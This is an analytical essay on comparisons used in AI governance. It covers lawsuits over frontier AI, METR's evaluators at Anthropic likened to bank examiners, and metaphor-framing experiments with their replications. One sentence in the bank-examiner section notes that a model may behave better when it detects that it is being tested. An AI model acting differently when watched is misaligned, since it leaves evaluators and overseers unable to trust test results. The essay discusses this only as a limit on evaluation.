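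Several states have asked for less. According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A company could meet Florida's condition, but the other states' condition may amount to a ban because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model is aligned.

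Another suit treats slower development as the injury. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, which may have harmed paying subscribers. Subscribers who want better models do lose something if developers agree to wait. That loss is easy to count under laws designed to protect buyers, but the benefit of waiting goes mostly to people outside the sale.

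### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic made a narrower comparison in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six staff of the evaluator METR had access to the company much like an employee's, and it likened them to resident bank examiners. The comparison is limited to one arrangement, in which outsiders work inside a company and see its records.

In the United States, government agencies examine most banks every 12 to 18 months and supervise the largest ones continuously, with teams assigned to a single bank. Examiners pick a sample of loans, read the files and judge whether the borrowers will repay, without waiting for a customer to complain. Suppose a bank values a $10 million loan to a hotel at its full amount, but an examiner finds that the hotel has missed payments and expects the bank to recover only half. The bank then has to allow for a $5 million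 loss. If many loans turn out like this, the bank is weaker than it claimed and may have to raise money or lend less.

Governments supervise banks this closely partly because they insure deposits, and a failing bank can hurt people who never used it. The same reasoning applies to AI if the worst harms would fall on outsiders and cost more than a developer could pay. Bank supervision also begins long before any customer loses money, so on both points it is a better model for AI than consumer law is. Anthropic copied only part of it:

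| | Resident bank examiners | METR staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The law requires it | The company agreed to it |
| What they see | Any of the bank's records | Much of what an employee can see |
| Who reads their findings | The bank and its regulators | The public, apart from redactions |
| What happens if the company ignores them | The agency can give orders, impose fines, remove managers and help close the bank | METR can publish its objections |

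METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner. Bank examination reports are confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors, whereas Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions, which it describes as narrow. But in METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, the redactions covered most of the key evidence. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

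METR also lacks the legal status of a bank examiner. The law gives special protection to what bank examiners learn, which makes it easier for a bank to be open with them. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation includes the nonprofit. A developer that expects the FTC to collect its evaluators' notes may show the evaluators less.

Testing AI models is also harder than examining bank loans. Examiners have graded loans for generations and know what a bad one looks like, while METR has to invent many of its measurements. And a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested, a problem examiners don't have with loans.

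Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though Federal Reserve supervisors had access to it. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as for similar banks, and had not made it fix the problems in time, although they had the power to give orders. If METR's staff find a serious problem at Anthropic, they can only persuade the company to fix it, or publish what they know and hope that someone with more power acts.

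## Do comparisons change what people think and what governments do?

The EU's AI Act exempts most research and testing before a model's release. Legislators may have included this exemption because they compared AI to ordinary products, which rarely hurt the public before they go on sale. Or they may have already wanted to leave researchers alone and found product law a convenient model. Most claims that a comparison influenced a policy are uncertain for the same reason.

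### From invention to court rulings

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the 55 comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI review, sorts them into five groups: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. He puts markets and bureaucracies in the group about what AI is, and nuclear weapons and electricity in the group about use. Maas argues that comparisons matter at five stages of society's response to a technology, but the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

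| Stage | An example Maas gives | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" kept engineers and investors interested in the early 2000s | An argument Maas reports from other writers |
| Research on effects | Legal scholars studied software more productively because code resembles legal text | An argument Maas reports, with no comparison case |
| Reaching the political agenda | Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers | An argument Maas reports. The same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots" |
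| Making policy | Asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced early debates about nanotechnology | History, plus an experiment about crime |
| Laws and court rulings | US judges treated search engines like newspaper editors | Published rulings |

The evidence from courts is the strongest, because judges have to write down their reasons and a comparison can settle which rule applies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users write. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a dentist has lost her license. Its developer may get some of that protection if a court treats the chatbot like a search engine, but the dentist may be able to sue if the court treats it as an author.

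Even so, a judge may first decide who ought to win and then pick a comparison that supports that result. The parties to a lawsuit certainly pick comparisons this way. People suing the makers of AI image generators called the generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures they were trained on. Critics of the suits compared the generators to an art inspector who only takes measurements.

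Maas's best example from government is the US military's description of the internet as a "domain" of conflict, like land, sea, air and space. Maas writes that this label expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. That is plausible, but the Pentagon had another reason to set up a new command, because malicious software from a USB drive had got into classified military networks in 2008.

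Sometimes the politics clearly came before the comparison. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns in the Soviet Union attacked cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers also rejected the comparison between people and machines, and according to Maas this turned researchers away from thinking machines for decades. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the term "AI" until 1987. So a comparison that people adopt for political reasons may still have effects of its own.

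### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments can separate the effect of a comparison from the motives of whoever chose it. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes the best-known one, in which 485 students read a short report about crime in a fictional city. Half read that "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison", and half read that crime was a virus infecting it. The beast version also described crime as "lurking in" every neighborhood, where the virus version used "plaguing". Both versions gave the same crime figures.

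The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Of those who had read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest mostly proposed reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% picked out the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them.

In further experiments, changing just one word, from "beast" to "virus", produced a similar gap. There was no gap when people only thought of a synonym for one of those words before reading a version without the metaphor. The gap was also absent when the metaphor came in the last sentence, which suggests that it works by changing how people understand what they read next. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that the metaphor made more difference than political party, since Republicans were only about 8 percentage points more likely than others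 to favor enforcement.

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that describing crime as a beast or a virus affected people's answers even when they chose from a list of measures. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reported four experiments that used a similar list and added a neutral version calling crime a "problem". It found no effect of the metaphor. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average scores on a scale from 0 for pure reform to 2 for pure enforcement were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

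Reading about crime at all seemed to increase support for enforcement. In the two experiments where Steen and colleagues asked for people's views beforehand, support rose after the report from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. However, the earlier question was about the country's top ten cities and the later one was about a city where crime was rising fast, so some people may have thought the two situations needed different policies.

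Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, answered that one item on the list, neighborhood watch programs, had changed its meaning. In their earlier research, 35 people had rated these programs as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but in 2014, 242 people rated them closer to reform. When they counted the programs as reform and combined data from the largest Dutch-led experiment with new data of their own, the effect reappeared but was much smaller. Under the old classification, it ran in the opposite direction from the one they had predicted.

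| Experiment | People | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, students' own proposals | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2015, combined data, reclassified | 876 | 34.0% | 29.6% | 4 |
| 2015, two options only | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% | 8 |

An effect that changes direction with the classification of one answer is weak evidence. The experiment with two options avoids this problem, because people had to choose between more street patrols and better education. With two groups of about 260 people, the margin of error on the gap is

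1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 260 + 0.534 × 0.466 / 260) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 points either way. The true effect could therefore be anything from zero to about 16 points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky do report a statistically significant result, but their test asked whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. In the same experiment, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points, so party now mattered far more than the metaphor.

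In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people and reported a successful replication. About a quarter of the participants proposed enforcement and reform equally. The effect was significant only after the researchers excluded these people and tested for a difference in the expected direction alone. With the original method of counting mixed answers, it was not significant.

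Together, the experiments suggest that one word shifts opinion by perhaps 5 points, if at all. A comparison in a real debate could have a larger effect, because people hear it for years and with arguments attached, or a smaller one, because they also hear rival comparisons. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviews 109 studies and finds that scholars who analyze political texts tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do, so results from one kind of research may not apply to the other. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude from a broader review that framing is powerful but that its effects "are not inevitable", because people can always describe an issue to themselves in another way.

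### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked members of the US public to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" and then answer questions about trusting and using AI. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and used software to help sort the 11,790 usable answers into 20 main groups.

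The most common metaphors for AI in the survey were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). One person called it "a tame wolf", and 57 people called it some kind of thief. None of the 20 groups of answers was about corporations, bureaucracies or nuclear weapons. That may be because people were asked for a metaphor for how AI works, which doesn't invite them to say how dangerous it is. Or the comparisons that specialists argue about may have barely reached the public.

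The researchers classed a comparison such as "AI is a teacher" as human-like if "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", which they checked with a language model. The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons to a friend, a teacher or an assistant became more common, and comparisons to a computer or a search engine became rarer. A measure of warmth rose by 41%, while a measure of competence fell by 8%.

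Cheng and colleagues describe these perceptions as strong predictors of trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, but the comparisons contribute less than the headline figures suggest:

| Information used | Variation in trust explained | Variation in willingness to adopt explained |
|---|---|---|
| Date, age, gender, race and use of AI | 12% | 10% |
| Adding the 20 groups of metaphors | 3 points more | 2 points more |
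| Adding warmth, competence and human-likeness | 6 points more | 5 points more |
| Everything together | 21% | 18% |

(The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding.) More than half of what the model explains comes from who people are and how much they already use AI. The survey also can't show that calling AI a friend makes anyone trust it. Good experiences with a chatbot may lead someone both to trust it and to call it a friend, and Cheng and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions.

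### Which came first, the comparison or the policy?

Causes are even harder to identify in politics, because people choose their words to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians use talk of an AI arms race with China to hold back regulation. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, among others, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules.

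But Cruz disliked regulating technology long before this. In 2014 he opposed net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and called it "Obamacare for the Internet". So the arms race comparison probably didn't give him his view. It may still persuade an undecided colleague, which is presumably why he uses it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky told people that one official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, then asked which policy each official supported. People tended to match patrols and prison sentences with the beast metaphor, and education and jobs with the virus metaphor. If listeners connect metaphors with policies, a politician who already wants more prisons has a good reason to call crime a beast.

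A comparison and a policy can also change together because something else caused both changes. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention that Ronald Reagan declared a war on drugs in the 1980s and that harsher sentences followed. Public fear of crime could explain both. The language of war was also compatible with a different policy. Richard Nixon had already called for an "all-out offensive" against drug abuse in 1971, but his administration put most of its anti-drug money into treatment.

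People have used comparisons with AI just as flexibly. Ben Thompson used Dario Amodei's nuclear comparison against Amodei's company, and the scholars in Sophia Hatz's review drew many different policy conclusions from the same nuclear history. The person close to DOGE who said that AGI would soon replace expert staff may have wanted to cut those jobs anyway.

### How to tell them apart

Researchers could test whether comparisons change public opinion by using random assignment, as in the crime experiments. Everyone would read the same facts about AI, but each person would be randomly assigned a version that compares AI to nuclear weapons, compares it to electricity, or makes no comparison. Researchers would then ask whether the government should license AI developers. The dispute over neighborhood watch programs shows that they should decide how to classify every answer before they collect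 any.

They would also need a lot of people. Suppose opinion on licensing is about evenly split and the true effect is 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

where 7.84 is a constant that comes from those two percentages. The three versions together would take about 4,700 people. The largest experiment by Steen and colleagues divided 1,026 people among six versions, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

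A survey like this would show how a comparison affects a person's views within a few minutes. Governments act over months, with input from advisers and lobbyists, so the order of events is more informative. Suppose a senator supports licensing in March, starts to talk about a race with China in June, and opposes licensing in September. That is better evidence that the comparison influenced her than if she had changed her words and her position in the same speech, but it isn't proof, because a donor might have persuaded her in May to change both.

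To find out when such changes happened across thousands of speeches, researchers need a consistent way to label comparisons. In *Narrative Frames* (2026), Daniel Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, offers a set of labels for debates about AI. He grouped 685 metaphors from an existing database by theme and checked the groups against 82 earlier studies of metaphor in politics, which gave him 49 "narrative frames". He suggests that language models could eventually do the labeling on a large scale.

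Stone offers a way to classify comparisons but has not tested their effects. He cites experiments, including Thibodeau and Boroditsky's, as evidence that metaphors can overcome fixed political views. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 results give little support for this. Republicans' answers matched the metaphor they had read only 49% of the time, about what chance would produce, compared with 63% for everyone else.

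The most direct test would randomly assign lawmakers to see different comparisons. An independent research service could send every congressional office the same briefing on AI, with the nuclear comparison in half the copies and the electricity comparison in the other half. If the two groups later sponsored different bills, the comparison would be the most likely reason. But Congress has only 535 voting members, so even if all of them took part, the test could reliably detect only an effect of about 12 percentage points or more.
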